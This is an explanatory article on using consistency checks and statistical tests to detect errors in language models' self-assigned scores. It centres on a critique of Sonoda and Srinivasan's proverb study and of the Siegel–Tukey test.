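The same inequality bounds the average error over a large set of pairs. Because $|e| + |e'|$ is at least as large as the gap, the average size of the two errors is at least half the gap. If a model's scores for equally good answers differ by 2 points on average, its scores are off by at least 1 point on average.

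Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this reasoning to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the position makes no difference to the game. They generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's ratings of the equivalent boards.

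The ratings differed by more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09% (about 180 positions). When two ratings should be equal, at least one must be off by at least half the difference between them, so the program was off by more than 0.25 at least once for each of those 180 or so positions.

If the answers differ in quality by $d$, some of the gap is legitimate, and the bound falls:

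$$\max(|e|, |e'|) \ge \frac{|s - s'| - d}{2}$$

If a model scores two answers 9 and 3, but the answers deserve scores only 2 points apart, at least one score is off by 2 points or more. If they deserve scores 6 points apart, the bound is zero and the gap is no evidence of an error. A researcher who doesn't know $d$ exactly but is confident that it is at most 2 can still conclude that at least one score is off by at least 2 points.

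This formula assumes that the better answer got the higher score, which is the case most favourable to the scorer. If the better answer got the 3 instead, the difference in quality adds to the gap, and one score must be off by at least (6 + 2)/2 = 4 points.

### Errors that cancel

Subtracting one score from the other removes the true quality, but it also removes any error the two scores share. Suppose both explanations of the proverb deserve a 4 and the model gives both a 9. Each score is off by 5 points, but the gap between them is zero. Ownership bias, which raises a model's confidence in answers presented as its own, can also go undetected if it raises both scores equally.

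Chen and colleagues chose their second input to reduce this danger. If the route program updates its distances incorrectly, it will probably make a different mistake when it starts from the other end. A paraphrased question is less likely to produce a different mistake. If a model answers that "a stitch in time saves nine" is only advice about sewing, it will probably give the same answer however the user words the question.

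Matta and colleagues found an extreme case in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of only 0.025 between paraphrases. On a separate set of factual questions, its calibration error, which is measured much like the ECE but with squared gaps, was 0.778. The model was close to certain of nearly every answer, so its confidence could vary little.

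Scores can be consistent and well calibrated but still not help distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues simulated a scorer that bases its confidence on how hard the question is and ignores the answer. Across 100,000 simulated questions with ten answers each, it always gave equivalent answers equal confidence, and its ECE was only 0.01. Its AUROC was 0.83 because answers to easy questions are more often correct. But it gave every answer to the same question the same confidence, so it wouldn't help a developer choose among drafts.

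To detect such a scorer, researchers need answers that should get different scores. Suppose one answer should get a 10 and another a 2, but both get a 9. The scores should be 8 points apart, so at least one must be off by 4 or more. The reasoning is the same as for the half-gap bound, but someone has to know how far apart the scores should be.

### Grades of equivalence

The safest rewordings change the least. The made-up examples below all start from the question "What does 'a stitch in time saves nine' mean?"

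| Change | Reworded question | Is the correct answer the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | What does a stitch in time saves nine mean? | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Can you explain the saying "a stitch in time saves nine"? | Yes, although "explain" may invite a longer answer |
| One word swapped | What does "a stitch in time saves ten" mean? | Nearly, but a good answer might mention the altered number |
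| Different saying, similar moral | What does "prevention is better than cure" mean? | Only in part: one saying is about fixing a small problem early, the other about avoiding it |

Two questions that differ only in punctuation are almost certainly equivalent, but a model may still give them different answers. In the cirque example, a few extra spaces turned a right answer into a wrong one. With two different sayings, neither the questions nor the answers are certain to be equivalent. Sonoda and Srinivasan mostly used pairs like those in the last two rows, and some of their pairs may not be equivalent.

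The strictest rewordings come from laws of logic. Zhou and colleagues took reasoning problems that have an exact logical form, rewrote that form in 20 ways that preserve its meaning, and translated the results back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". They then asked six models whether each problem's conclusion followed from its premises.

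The models gave inconsistent answers for 20.8% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) to 29.4% (DeepSeek Reasoner) of the 3,091 pairs, with GPT-5.2 at 26.8%. Replacing meaningful terms with abstract symbols, which left the logic the same, caused inconsistent answers more often than changing the premises did. After one such replacement, a model changed its answer from "true" to "unknown".

GPT-5.4 screened 360 of the violations, and people checked the 54 it flagged. They found five false alarms, or about 1.4% of the 360. Four came from faulty translations into English and one from a misread answer. The real share may be somewhat higher, because people didn't check the other 306 cases.

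This precision limits the kinds of question researchers can test, since logic alone can't show that two proverbs are equivalent. More generally, Fluri and colleagues explain that every violation of a strict rule is a real error, but strict rules find fewer errors. Looser rules find more possible errors, which a person then has to check.

### How often the alarms are false

Cho and colleagues tested looser rules. They found 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks in the literature and built 36 of them into a tool called LLMORPH. The user supplies a model, a task and a list of texts, but doesn't need to supply correct answers. LLMORPH alters each text, sends both versions to the model and reports the pairs whose outputs break the relation.

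The researchers ran about 561,000 of these tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relationship between two things in a text. On average, the models broke a relation in 18% of the tests. The rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. GPT-4 had the lowest overall rate, 14%, and Hermes 2 had the highest, 21%.

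The researchers checked 967 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% false alarms. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations could differ. The 2026 paper on the tool reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

Most often, the cause was that the alteration changed the text too much or too little. One misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Some word swaps preserve the correct answer in one task but not in another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about a building doesn't change the correct answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly make the review seem more positive.

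Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. LLMORPH turns free-text answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and treats two answers as equivalent if their similarity is at least 0.8. This method sometimes failed to match "unknown" with a paraphrase. It also counted "son" and "successor" as a contradiction, although Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. Numerical self-scores can be compared directly, but researchers still have to compare the answers to know whether the scores should agree.

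Many violations also appeared in some runs but not others. The researchers reran about 99,000 failed tests nine times on the same texts. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, although 62% failed in at least six.

The tests also missed many errors. Because the datasets came with correct answers, the researchers could see whether the model's answer to the original text was right. In about 27% of the tests, that answer was wrong but the pair passed, and in about 10% it was wrong and the pair failed. The tests therefore missed roughly 73% of the wrong original answers. In Zhou and colleagues' stricter tests, both answers were wrong and the errors went undetected in 10% to 29% of the pairs, depending on the model and the prompt.

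## The proverb study: procedure and results

In October 2024, Sonoda and Srinivasan, researchers at Fujitsu, applied this kind of check to self-scores. They arranged their proverb questions in pairs meant to have similar answers and looked for pairs whose scores were inconsistent.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo (which they call ChatGPT), GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3. All four have long been superseded. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives April 20, 2026 as the retirement date for Claude 3 Haiku, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the exact GPT versions in the study. The newest version of Anthropic's programming interface also rejects any request that sets a temperature, so nobody can reproduce the study's settings there. The results are a poor guide to current models, and the study is worth examining mainly for its method.

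### How the researchers built the pairs

Sonoda and Srinivasan chose proverbs because their meaning goes beyond the literal words and often carries over from one culture to another. They took proverbs from public collections, including Wikiquote and a list of sayings of the Gikuyu people of Kenya, and gave each one a partner, which produced about 100 pairs on each of three topics, 300 in all.

| Topic | How they made the partner | Original | Partner |
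|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Changed every gendered word | Clothes maketh the man | Clothes maketh the woman |
| Wisdom | Changed a detail or rephrased the saying | A bird in hand is worth two in a bush | A bird in hand is worth three in a bush |
| Society | Found a similar saying from another culture | The hyena calls another hyena worse than itself | The pot calling the kettle black |

Most of the questions ask what the proverb means or why people say it. Some of the wisdom questions instead ask for a sentence that justifies the proverb, a proverb with a similar meaning, or one with the opposite meaning.

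### The two prompts

The first prompt produces the five short answers. Its standing instruction puts the model "in charge of evaluating the soundness or appropriateness" of the topic (gender, wisdom or society). The user's part of the prompt is a request for the "best top five short statements to evaluate the following question", followed by the question.

The five sentences seem to have come from a single request, since the prompt asks for all of them at once. This differs from asking the same question five times, because a model writing a list has the earlier items in its context and usually avoids repeating them. The answers may therefore vary just because they were written as a list.

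With the second prompt, the model scored the accuracy of one answer at a time from 1 to 10, without seeing the other four answers or the partner question. The temperature was 0.7 for the answers and 0 for the scores. Each pair of questions yielded ten answers and ten scores per model, or about 12,000 of each in the whole study.

### Comparing the scores

The first detector compared the five scores for one question with the five scores for its partner. The researchers used the Siegel–Tukey test, which ranks the scores and mainly checks whether the two sets differ in spread. If the difference was significant at the 5% level, they assumed that the pair contained a scoring error.

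That follows only if the questions are equivalent and the answers equally good, and the detector checks neither.

### Comparing the texts

The second detector works on the wording of the answers. For each answer, the researchers computed how well the other four answers to the same question supported it. They used a *natural language inference* model, a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the first follows from the second (*entailment*) or conflicts with it (*contradiction*). Let $e_{ij}$ be the entailment probability that the classifier gives when it checks answer $i$ against answer $j$. The textual consistency of answer $i$, written $C_i$, is the average over the other four answers:

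$$C_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} e_{ij}}{4}$$

Suppose the classifier compares an answer with each of the other four and gives entailment probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.15. The answer's textual consistency is their average, 0.65. The researchers calculated five such values for each question and ran the Siegel–Tukey test on the two sets of five.

Because the entailment used in the formula runs in one direction, an answer with an extra detail can get a lower value than a vague one, even if the detail is correct. For example, "act early" follows from "act early and plan ahead", but not the other way round.

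The classifier also cannot mark two sentences as unrelated. Sonoda and Srinivasan describe its possible outputs as entailment, neutral and contradiction. But according to the classifier's web page, Hugging Face's *DeBERTa-v3 (large) fine-tuned to Multi-NLI (MNLI)*, its developer removed the neutral output, so the other two probabilities always add up to 1. If two answers make separate points about a proverb, the classifier still has to divide its probability between entailment and contradiction. A value near 0.5 may only mean that the answers are about different things.

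The idea came from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which used it to find invented facts. The researchers had GPT-3 write 238 articles in the style of Wikipedia, then drew 20 more responses to each prompt and checked every sentence of the article against them. Responses about a subject the model has learned well should mostly agree, whereas invented details are likely to differ from one response to the next. The researchers tested the method against the labels of human annotators, who had marked each of the 1,908 sentences as accurate or inaccurate. It found false sentences considerably better than methods that use token probabilities.

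Manakul and colleagues looked for errors in the text and found them. Sonoda and Srinivasan use a similar measurement to look for errors in the scores, but the text test doesn't use the scores. It would flag the same pairs if all 12,000 scores were replaced with random numbers.

They justify this by assuming that if the answers to one question agree with each other more than the answers to its partner do, the model has probably scored some of them wrongly. This assumption is weak. If a model explains one proverb clearly five times and gives five confused explanations of its partner, the text test may well flag the pair. The model's scoring was sound if it gave the clear answers 9s and the confused ones 3s, but wrong if it gave them all 9s, and the test can't distinguish these two cases.

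Textual consistency is also an unreliable sign of quality. When asked why people say that adversity makes a man wise, not rich, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an irrelevant reply about gender as "a social construct". That reply had a consistency of 0.943, presumably because the other four replies were on the same subject. The same model's correct explanation of "the early bird catches the worm" had a consistency of only 0.563.

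The text test could still help choose which pairs a person should look at, particularly when the scores are close. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an 8 to its explanation that "the squirrel walks in the dew" could indicate the squirrel's "playfulness or curiosity". It gave a 9 to its correct explanation of the paired saying, the early bird proverb. A one-point gap is unlikely to attract attention, but a reader who compares the two explanations can see that the 8 is far too high.

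### What the two tests flagged

Testing four models on about 300 pairs gave about 1,200 combinations. The score test flagged 245 of them, about one in five. Sonoda and Srinivasan then read the flagged pairs independently and recorded a false alarm if they found nothing wrong with any of the ten scores.

| Pairs flagged by the score test | Gender | Wisdom | Society | Total | False alarms (annotator 1, annotator 2) |
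|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39 | 17 | 15 | 71 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20 | 26 | 32 | 78 | 3, 5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19 | 14 | 24 | 57 | 1, 1 |
| Llama 3 | 13 | 8 | 18 | 39 | 2, 1 |
| All | 91 | 65 | 89 | 245 | 10, 12 |

The text test flagged 208 combinations.

| Pairs flagged by the text test | Gender | Wisdom | Society | Total | False alarms (annotator 1, annotator 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
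| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27 | 18 | 16 | 61 | 5, 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14 | 19 | 18 | 51 | 5, 7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12 | 16 | 9 | 37 | 2, 2 |
| Llama 3 | 17 | 25 | 17 | 59 | 5, 6 |
| All | 70 | 78 | 60 | 208 | 17, 19 |

Depending on the annotator, 4% or 5% of the pairs that the score test flagged were false alarms, as were 8% or 9% of those that the text test flagged. These low rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because one wrong score among ten was enough for a flag to count as correct, and the annotators didn't check the pairs that passed.

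Neither annotator recorded a false alarm among the 91 gender pairs that the score test flagged. With the text test, most false alarms were on wisdom (11 or 13 of the 78 flagged pairs, compared with three on each of the other topics). The wisdom questions include requests for similar and contrary proverbs. Several proverbs can be good answers to such a request without supporting one another, which may explain some of these false alarms.

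The two tests also rank the models differently. Llama 3 had the fewest pairs flagged for its scores but nearly the most flagged for its texts. GPT-4 Turbo had the most flagged for its scores and fewer than average for its texts. One would expect this if the tests measure different things, but the paper doesn't report how many pairs both tests flagged.

### Two patterns of wrong scores

Sonoda and Srinivasan found the same two patterns in all four models. In one, the model gave a high score to a poor answer, such as one that only repeated the proverb. GPT-3.5 Turbo probably did this with "turnips and greens, each have those who love them", a saying about differences in taste. It answered that some people "genuinely appreciate both turnips and greens" and gave this answer a 10.

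In the other pattern, the model gave a low score to a correct answer that was worded very differently from the proverb. Together, the patterns suggest that the models were partly scoring how closely an answer's words matched the question's. This weakness is plausible, and a researcher could test for it directly by having a model score a plain paraphrase and a near-repetition of the same proverb. The paper supports the second pattern less well than the first. It gives no count of either, and none of the low-scored answers it prints is clearly a correct explanation in different words.

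### Gender stereotypes and culture

The researchers interpret many of the failures as signs of bias. They report that the models seldom understood the feminine version of a proverb and wrote about gender stereotypes instead. GPT-4 Turbo explained "a man is judged by his deeds, not by his words" as meaning that actions reveal character better than words do, and scored this explanation 9. One of its replies to the version about a woman raised the question of whether the statement was a universal truth or a stereotype about women, and it scored that reply 4. Claude 3 Haiku responded similarly to "he that blames would buy" and "she that blames would buy", scoring its replies 9 and 5.

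The other two gender examples in the paper don't fit this reading as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the question about a *man* made wise by adversity with an irrelevant reply about gender, which it scored 1. It gave an 8 to its reply about the woman, which at least mentioned gaining wisdom through challenges. Llama 3 wrote about gender in both versions of "man has responsibility, not power" and gave the higher score, a 10, to the answer about women. The paper doesn't report how often the feminine version did worse, so we can't tell from these examples whether the reading is right.

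For the proverbs about society, Sonoda and Srinivasan concluded that the models understood popular English proverbs but often misread translated ones from other cultures. Llama 3 correctly explained the proverb about the pot and the kettle and scored its answer 10. It interpreted the hyena proverb as a saying about "self-awareness and humility", nearly the opposite of its meaning, and scored that answer 2.

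Later research confirms that models find some proverbs from other cultures difficult, but the difficulty depends on the task. In *MasalBench*, Kalhor and Bahrak (2026) tested eight newer models on Persian proverbs. Given a short dialogue in Persian, the models chose the speaker's intended meaning from four options with 90% to 94% accuracy. Their accuracy fell to between 65% and 79% when they had to choose which of two English proverbs was equivalent to a Persian one, a task on which guessing would give 50%.

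In *WISDOM*, Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) collected 39,838 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties and tested seven models on them. All seven struggled with proverbs specific to one culture and with those from dialects and languages with little written material. Commercial models did clearly better than open ones.

A model that scores its answers one at a time only needs to understand each proverb, not recognise that two proverbs are equivalent. The first of Kalhor and Bahrak's tasks is therefore closer to what the proverb study required, although their models were given the proverbs in the original language, with a dialogue to help.

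Familiarity may also explain part of the difference. "The early bird catches the worm" probably appears thousands of times in a model's training text, often with an explanation, and "the squirrel walks in the dew" hardly ever. Many of the partners that the researchers made up, such as "the early crow catches the bug" in the wisdom set, are probably just as rare. Separating culture from familiarity would require testing rare English proverbs as well as rare foreign ones.

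### Pairs that are not equivalent

In one of the wisdom pairs, one question asks for a proverb that contradicts "opposites attract", and the other asks for one that contradicts "birds of a feather flock together". Macmillan's *Similarity*, a textbook passage on attraction, calls these two sayings "contradictory clichés". Each saying is a correct answer to the question about the other, so the two questions call for opposite answers.

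Llama 3 answered the first question with "Like seeks like" and scored it 10. It answered the second with "Different minds think alike", which isn't an established proverb and doesn't fit, and scored it 2. The questions aren't equivalent, so the eight-point gap is not evidence of a scoring error.

The gender pairs have a subtler problem because "man" in many old proverbs means people in general, as in "clothes maketh the man". Changing the word to "woman" limits the saying to women, so the two versions differ in more than gender. A model that then mentions women may be responding reasonably to an unusual sentence. Stereotypes may still affect the answers, but these pairs can't isolate their effect.

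Some of the paired proverbs are oddly worded. The researchers matched "potatoes are not praised when they are dug out" with "the fruit of pudding is the eating", a garbled form of "the proof of the pudding is in the eating". In one of its answers, Claude 3 Haiku called the garbled version a "non-sequitur" with no clear meaning, and it scored that answer 1. The pair was meant to test understanding across cultures, but the model had trouble with the altered English wording.

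Chafik and colleagues were stricter about equivalence. Native speakers checked that each proverb was in conventional use and linked it to an English proverb only if both carried the same lesson in normal use. They rejected or sent back for revision any pair that merely shared a topic or was a weak paraphrase. These checks would have excluded the contradictory pair and the partners that nobody uses as proverbs.

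Sonoda and Srinivasan print fewer than 30 of their 300 pairs, so a reader can't tell what share of the full set is doubtful. Most of the printed pairs are closer in meaning than the sayings about attraction. For example, "One is never too old to learn" and "age is no barrier to learning" make a reasonable pair.

### Replies that follow the prompt without answering the question

The wording of the first prompt may have caused some of the differences. The question is what a proverb means, which requires an explanation, but the surrounding prompt calls for statements to *evaluate* the question, with no added explanations. A model could therefore reasonably respond with points to consider when assessing the saying.

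GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes did so. Of the 24 replies printed in the paper's examples of inconsistency, six are questions or instructions for an evaluator, such as "Is the metaphor used appropriate and understandable?" All six come from these two models. In each of the three GPT-4 Turbo examples, one version of the proverb drew an explanation and the other drew a question or instruction:

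| Version that drew an explanation | Score | Version that drew a question or instruction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is judged by his deeds, not by his words | 9 | A woman is judged by her deeds, not by her words | 4 |
| Experience is the comb that nature gives us when we are bald | 10 | Experience is the hairband that nature gives us when we are bald | 6 |
| Where there is a crippled don't imitate the disability | 8 | Where there is a deaf don't imitate the disability | 6 |

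The scoring prompt asks how accurately the text answers the question but omits the earlier request for statements to evaluate it. A reply that followed the first prompt can therefore score poorly under the second. The type of reply may differ by chance from one request to the next, which could explain the gap in all three rows without any fault in the scoring.

The first prompt also affects the results on gender because its standing instruction names the topic. A model told to evaluate the appropriateness of "gender" may write about gender whatever the proverb says, which would explain the reply about gender as a social construct to a question about a man and adversity. Both versions of each proverb came with the same instruction, so the instruction alone can't explain a difference between them, but it may have made the word "woman" more likely to prompt a reply about stereotypes. Running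 the same pairs without the topic in the prompt would show how much of the effect remains.

### Limits the researchers state

Sonoda and Srinivasan acknowledge that their method doesn't find every error, because they examined only the pairs that the tests flagged. They also used only one main scale and a fixed number of answers per question.

The researchers also tried a scale from 1 to 3. Nearly all the scores were 2 or 3, and the researchers report more scoring errors than on the longer scale. The scores were also harder to check by hand, especially the 2s. A 2 could fit an answer that is half wrong or one that is correct but lacks detail, so an annotator can seldom be confident that the score is wrong. The researchers left a rigorous comparison of different scales to future work.

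## What the statistical test can and cannot detect

The proverb study used the Siegel–Tukey test, which compares the spread of two sets of scores, to decide which pairs of questions to classify as inconsistent. The made-up examples below show which inconsistencies the test detects.

### How the test ranks the scores

Suppose a model gives its five answers to question A the scores 1, 2, 9, 10 and 10, and its five answers to question B the scores 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The averages are almost the same (6.4 and 6.6), but the scores for A are much more scattered.

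The test pools the ten scores, sorts them and ranks them from the outside in. The lowest score gets rank 1, the two highest get 2 and 3, the next two lowest get 4 and 5, and so on.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A | A | B | B | B | B | B | A | A | A |
| Rank | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The ranks add up to 16 for A and 39 for B. Extreme scores get low ranks, so a low sum means a wide spread. If the two sets were equally spread, each sum would be close to 27.5.

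The test checks whether 16 is unusually low by comparing it with the sums from every possible division of ten ranks into two groups of five. There are 252 divisions, all equally likely if the two sets of scores come from the same source. Group A's sum is 16 or less in two of them and 39 or more in another two. The *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this uneven by chance, is therefore 4/252, or 0.016. This is below the 5% threshold that Sonoda and Srinivasan used, so the test flags the pair.

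### Differences in level

Now suppose the model gives every answer to A a 9 and every answer to B a 3. The 3s get ranks 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9, for a total of 27, and the 9s get ranks 2, 3, 6, 7 and 10, for a total of 28. Ten ranks can't be split more evenly, so the p-value from the standard tables is 1 and the pair passes. If the answers are equally good, the test has missed a six-point inconsistency between the scores for A and B.

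The sums are 27 and 28 whenever every score for one question is below every score for the other. Scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 for one question and five 10s for the other therefore give these sums, although the two sets differ in spread as well as level.

Real Statistics' *Siegel-Tukey Test for Equal Variability* lists equal medians among the test's assumptions, and O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Tests on scale difference* calls that assumption "crucial". *Rank Tests of Dispersion* (Moses, 1963) showed that no test that uses only ranks can compare spread satisfactorily without some strong restriction, such as equal or known medians.

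Sonoda and Srinivasan include equal medians in their null hypothesis, the statement the test is used to reject, but their alternative hypothesis mentions only a difference in spread. They don't report checking whether the medians were equal. The test compared the spread of all five scores on each side, but their printed examples show only one answer from each question, with scores such as 10 and 2, which makes the method look like a comparison of how high the scores are.

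A standard correction would make the problem worse. Ansari and Bradley (1960), in *Rank-Sum Tests for Dispersions*, suggested subtracting each sample's median before applying a closely related test. This makes sense when comparing the precision of two instruments, where a constant difference between the readings is a nuisance. With self-scores, the difference in level may be the inconsistency the researcher wants to find, and the correction would remove it by turning the five 9s and the five 3s all into zeros.

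#### Tests that compare level

A *permutation test* on the averages finds a difference in the pair that the Siegel–Tukey test missed. The University of Wisconsin course notes *Testing for Differences in Location or Dispersion* explain the method with a small experiment. The researcher calculates the difference between the two averages, then recalculates it for every way of dividing the same numbers into two groups. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the original one. For five 9s and five 3s, only 2 of the 252 divisions give a difference of six points, so the p-value is 0.008.

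The third column in this table ignores ties between scores, which can complicate the result.

| Scores for A | Scores for B | Siegel–Tukey p-value | Permutation test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 9, 10, 10 | 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 0.016 | 1.000 |
| 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.000 | 0.008 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.000 | 0.008 |

The Mann–Whitney test, or Wilcoxon rank-sum test, is a common alternative. It ranks the pooled scores from lowest to highest and adds up each group's ranks. In the second row of the table, the sums are 40 and 15, the most uneven result possible, and the p-value is again 0.008. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* points out that differences in spread can also affect the test's result, so it isn't purely a test of level.

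The Lepage test can detect both kinds of difference because it combines the Mann–Whitney test with Ansari and Bradley's test of spread in a single number. Hussain and Tsagris (2025) describe the test and try to improve it in *Enhanced Lepage-type test statistics for location-scale shifts with right-skewed data*. Counting all 252 divisions and ignoring ties gives a p-value of 0.024 for the first row of the table and 0.008 for the second, so the Lepage test would flag both pairs.

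### Five scores per question

With five scores on each side and no ties, the Siegel–Tukey test can produce only 13 different p-values. *Improved q-values for discrete uniform and homogeneous tests* (Cousido-Rocha, de Uña-Álvarez and Döhler, 2020) lists them. The four smallest are 1/126, 2/126, 4/126 (0.032) and 7/126 (0.056). The 5% threshold falls between the last two, so the test flags 3.2% of pairs by chance, not 5%.

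That 3.2% corresponds to 8 of the 252 divisions. In all eight, one question has both the lowest score and the two highest, while most or all of the other question's scores lie in between. Without ties, no other pattern can trigger a flag.

The result can also depend on where the ranking starts. For example, one set of scores might be 1, 3, 8, 9 and 10, and the other 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If rank 1 goes to the lowest score, the first set's ranks add up to 17, the p-value is 0.032 and the test flags the pair. If rank 1 goes to the highest score, the sum is 18, the p-value is 0.056 and the test does not flag the pair. Ansari and Bradley's test avoids this problem by ranking from both ends at once.

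Tests of spread also need more data than tests of level. According to the Wisconsin notes, detecting a fivefold difference in variance 90% of the time takes at least 20 measurements per group. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a fivefold difference makes one set a little more than twice as spread out as the other.) Cousido-Rocha and colleagues simulated groups of four and five to study differences in level, but used groups of eight for differences in spread "to get some statistical power". With five scores per question, a pair of questions that passes the test may still have very different spreads.

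### Ties

Ties are unavoidable with whole-number scores, especially when a model gives mostly 8s and 9s. The usual treatment is to average the ranks of equal scores. The five 3s then each have rank 5.4 and the five 9s each have rank 5.6. The rank sums are still 27 and 28, but the p-value can change completely.

| How the p-value is calculated for five 9s and five 3s | p-value |
|---|---|
| Standard tables, which assume no ties | 1.000 |
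| Count of all 252 divisions of the averaged ranks | 0.008 |
| Normal approximation adjusted for ties | 0.003 |
| The same approximation with a continuity correction | 1.000 |

The second method gives a low value because only two of the 252 divisions keep all the 5.6s together. The normal approximation replaces the count with a bell curve. The continuity correction, which accounts for the whole difference here, moves the sum half a point towards the expected value because the sums are whole numbers and the curve is smooth.

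So some versions of the test would flag the 9s and 3s, but only because of a rank difference of 0.2 that is unrelated to spread. The example with scores of 6 to 10 against 1 to 5 has no ties, so it passes whichever method the researcher uses.

Common software handles ties in different ways. The manual page for PMCMRplus, an add-on to the statistics program R, is *Siegel-Tukey Rank Dispersion Test*, and it describes exact p-values for data without ties and approximate ones for data with them. The page for another R add-on, DescTools' *Siegel-Tukey Test For Equality In Variability*, describes a Wilcoxon test on tie-adjusted ranks. A continuity correction also changes the p-value, from 0.048 to 0.054 in a Real Statistics example with eight values per group. Sonoda and Srinivasan don't report their software or how they treated ties, so readers can't reproduce their results exactly, even from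 the original scores.

### How many flags to expect by chance

If every pair's scores came from a single source, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 60 of the study's roughly 1,200 combinations of model and pair. The test's actual false-alarm rate is 3.2% for untied scores, so it would flag about 38.

The score test flagged 245, so chance alone probably doesn't explain most of them. Dividing the expected number of false alarms by the number of flags gives a rough upper estimate of the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are false alarms. This estimate is 16% (38 out of 245) or 24% (60 out of 245) for the score test, and 18% or 29% for the text test, which had 208 flags.

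These estimates assume that the scores within each set are independent. That is doubtful, because an odd start or a misreading could affect several answers in the same list. Ties also change the false-alarm rate. The true figures could be higher or lower.

Researchers who run many tests often tighten the threshold. The strictest common method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00004 here. With five scores per question and no ties, the p-value can't fall below 0.008, so no pair could be flagged. Flagging a pair would take at least nine scores per question.

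The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the false discovery rate instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no larger than 0.05 times its position in the list, divided by the number of tests. It then accepts that result and all those before it. With 1,200 tests and no p-value below 0.008, it would accept nothing unless at least 191 pairs had the smallest possible p-value. The paper doesn't give the p-values for individual pairs, so we can't tell whether any would pass.

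Collecting more scores would solve the problem of low power, but the test would then also detect differences too small to matter. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama 3 model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two nearly identical wordings. The model answered "yes" about 87% of the time to one wording and 95% to the other. With enough responses, this difference will be statistically significant in an ordinary test, even though no user would care about it. *JudgeSense* (2026) states that the hypothesis of exactly zero difference between two prompts is false before anyone collects data.

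Acharyya and colleagues propose comparing a new question with a set of harmless rewordings. Their method estimates the probability of a "yes" for each rewording and flags the new question only if its probability is far enough from all of theirs. They developed the method for yes-or-no answers, so using it for scores from 1 to 10 would require extending it.

### Why the annotators' check is not enough

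Sonoda and Srinivasan's main evidence that the test works is that 95% or 96% of the pairs it flagged contained a wrong score. We can't tell whether this is impressive without knowing how often the pairs it didn't flag also contain one.

One wrong score among a pair's ten was enough to count as a success. If each score has a probability $q$ of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that a randomly chosen pair contains at least one wrong score is

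$$1 - (1-q)^{10}$$

| Share of all scores that are wrong | Share of random pairs that would count as a success |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 25% | 94% |
| 30% | 97% |

If a quarter of all scores were wrong, picking pairs at random would do almost as well as the test did. But errors probably aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a proverb may misgrade all its answers about it. In the extreme case where the five scores for a question are either all right or all wrong, a 25% error rate would make 44% of random pairs count as successes, and the test would be finding errors far more often than chance. The published results are compatible with either possibility.

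The same criterion explains how the annotators could find only 10 or 12 false alarms when chance might produce 38 or more flags. A pair that the test flags by chance still has ten scores, and if any of them is wrong, the flag counts as a success.

Agreement between the annotators doesn't settle the matter either. The paper reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, for each of the 12 combinations of model and topic. In six of them, both annotators found a wrong score in every flagged pair, and the paper gives a kappa of 1.0. But the formula then gives zero divided by zero, because two people who give every pair the same verdict would also agree perfectly by chance. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's wisdom pairs, where each annotator found two false alarms among 17, kappa was only 0.42.

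#### The pairs nobody checked

Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented screening programme in which 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of those 100 and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in five.

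Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans had biopsies, and these found five cases, which suggests about 50 among all 400. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 had biopsies, and these found 50 cases, which suggests about 67 among all 100. By these estimates, the scan caught only 67 of 117 cases, or 57%.

The proverb study has no equivalent of the 40 extra biopsies, because its annotators didn't look for wrong scores in the roughly 955 combinations that passed the score test. If 10% of those contain a wrong score, the test caught about 71% of all combinations with an error. If 60% do, it caught about 29%. We can't tell from the published data which figure is closer to the truth.

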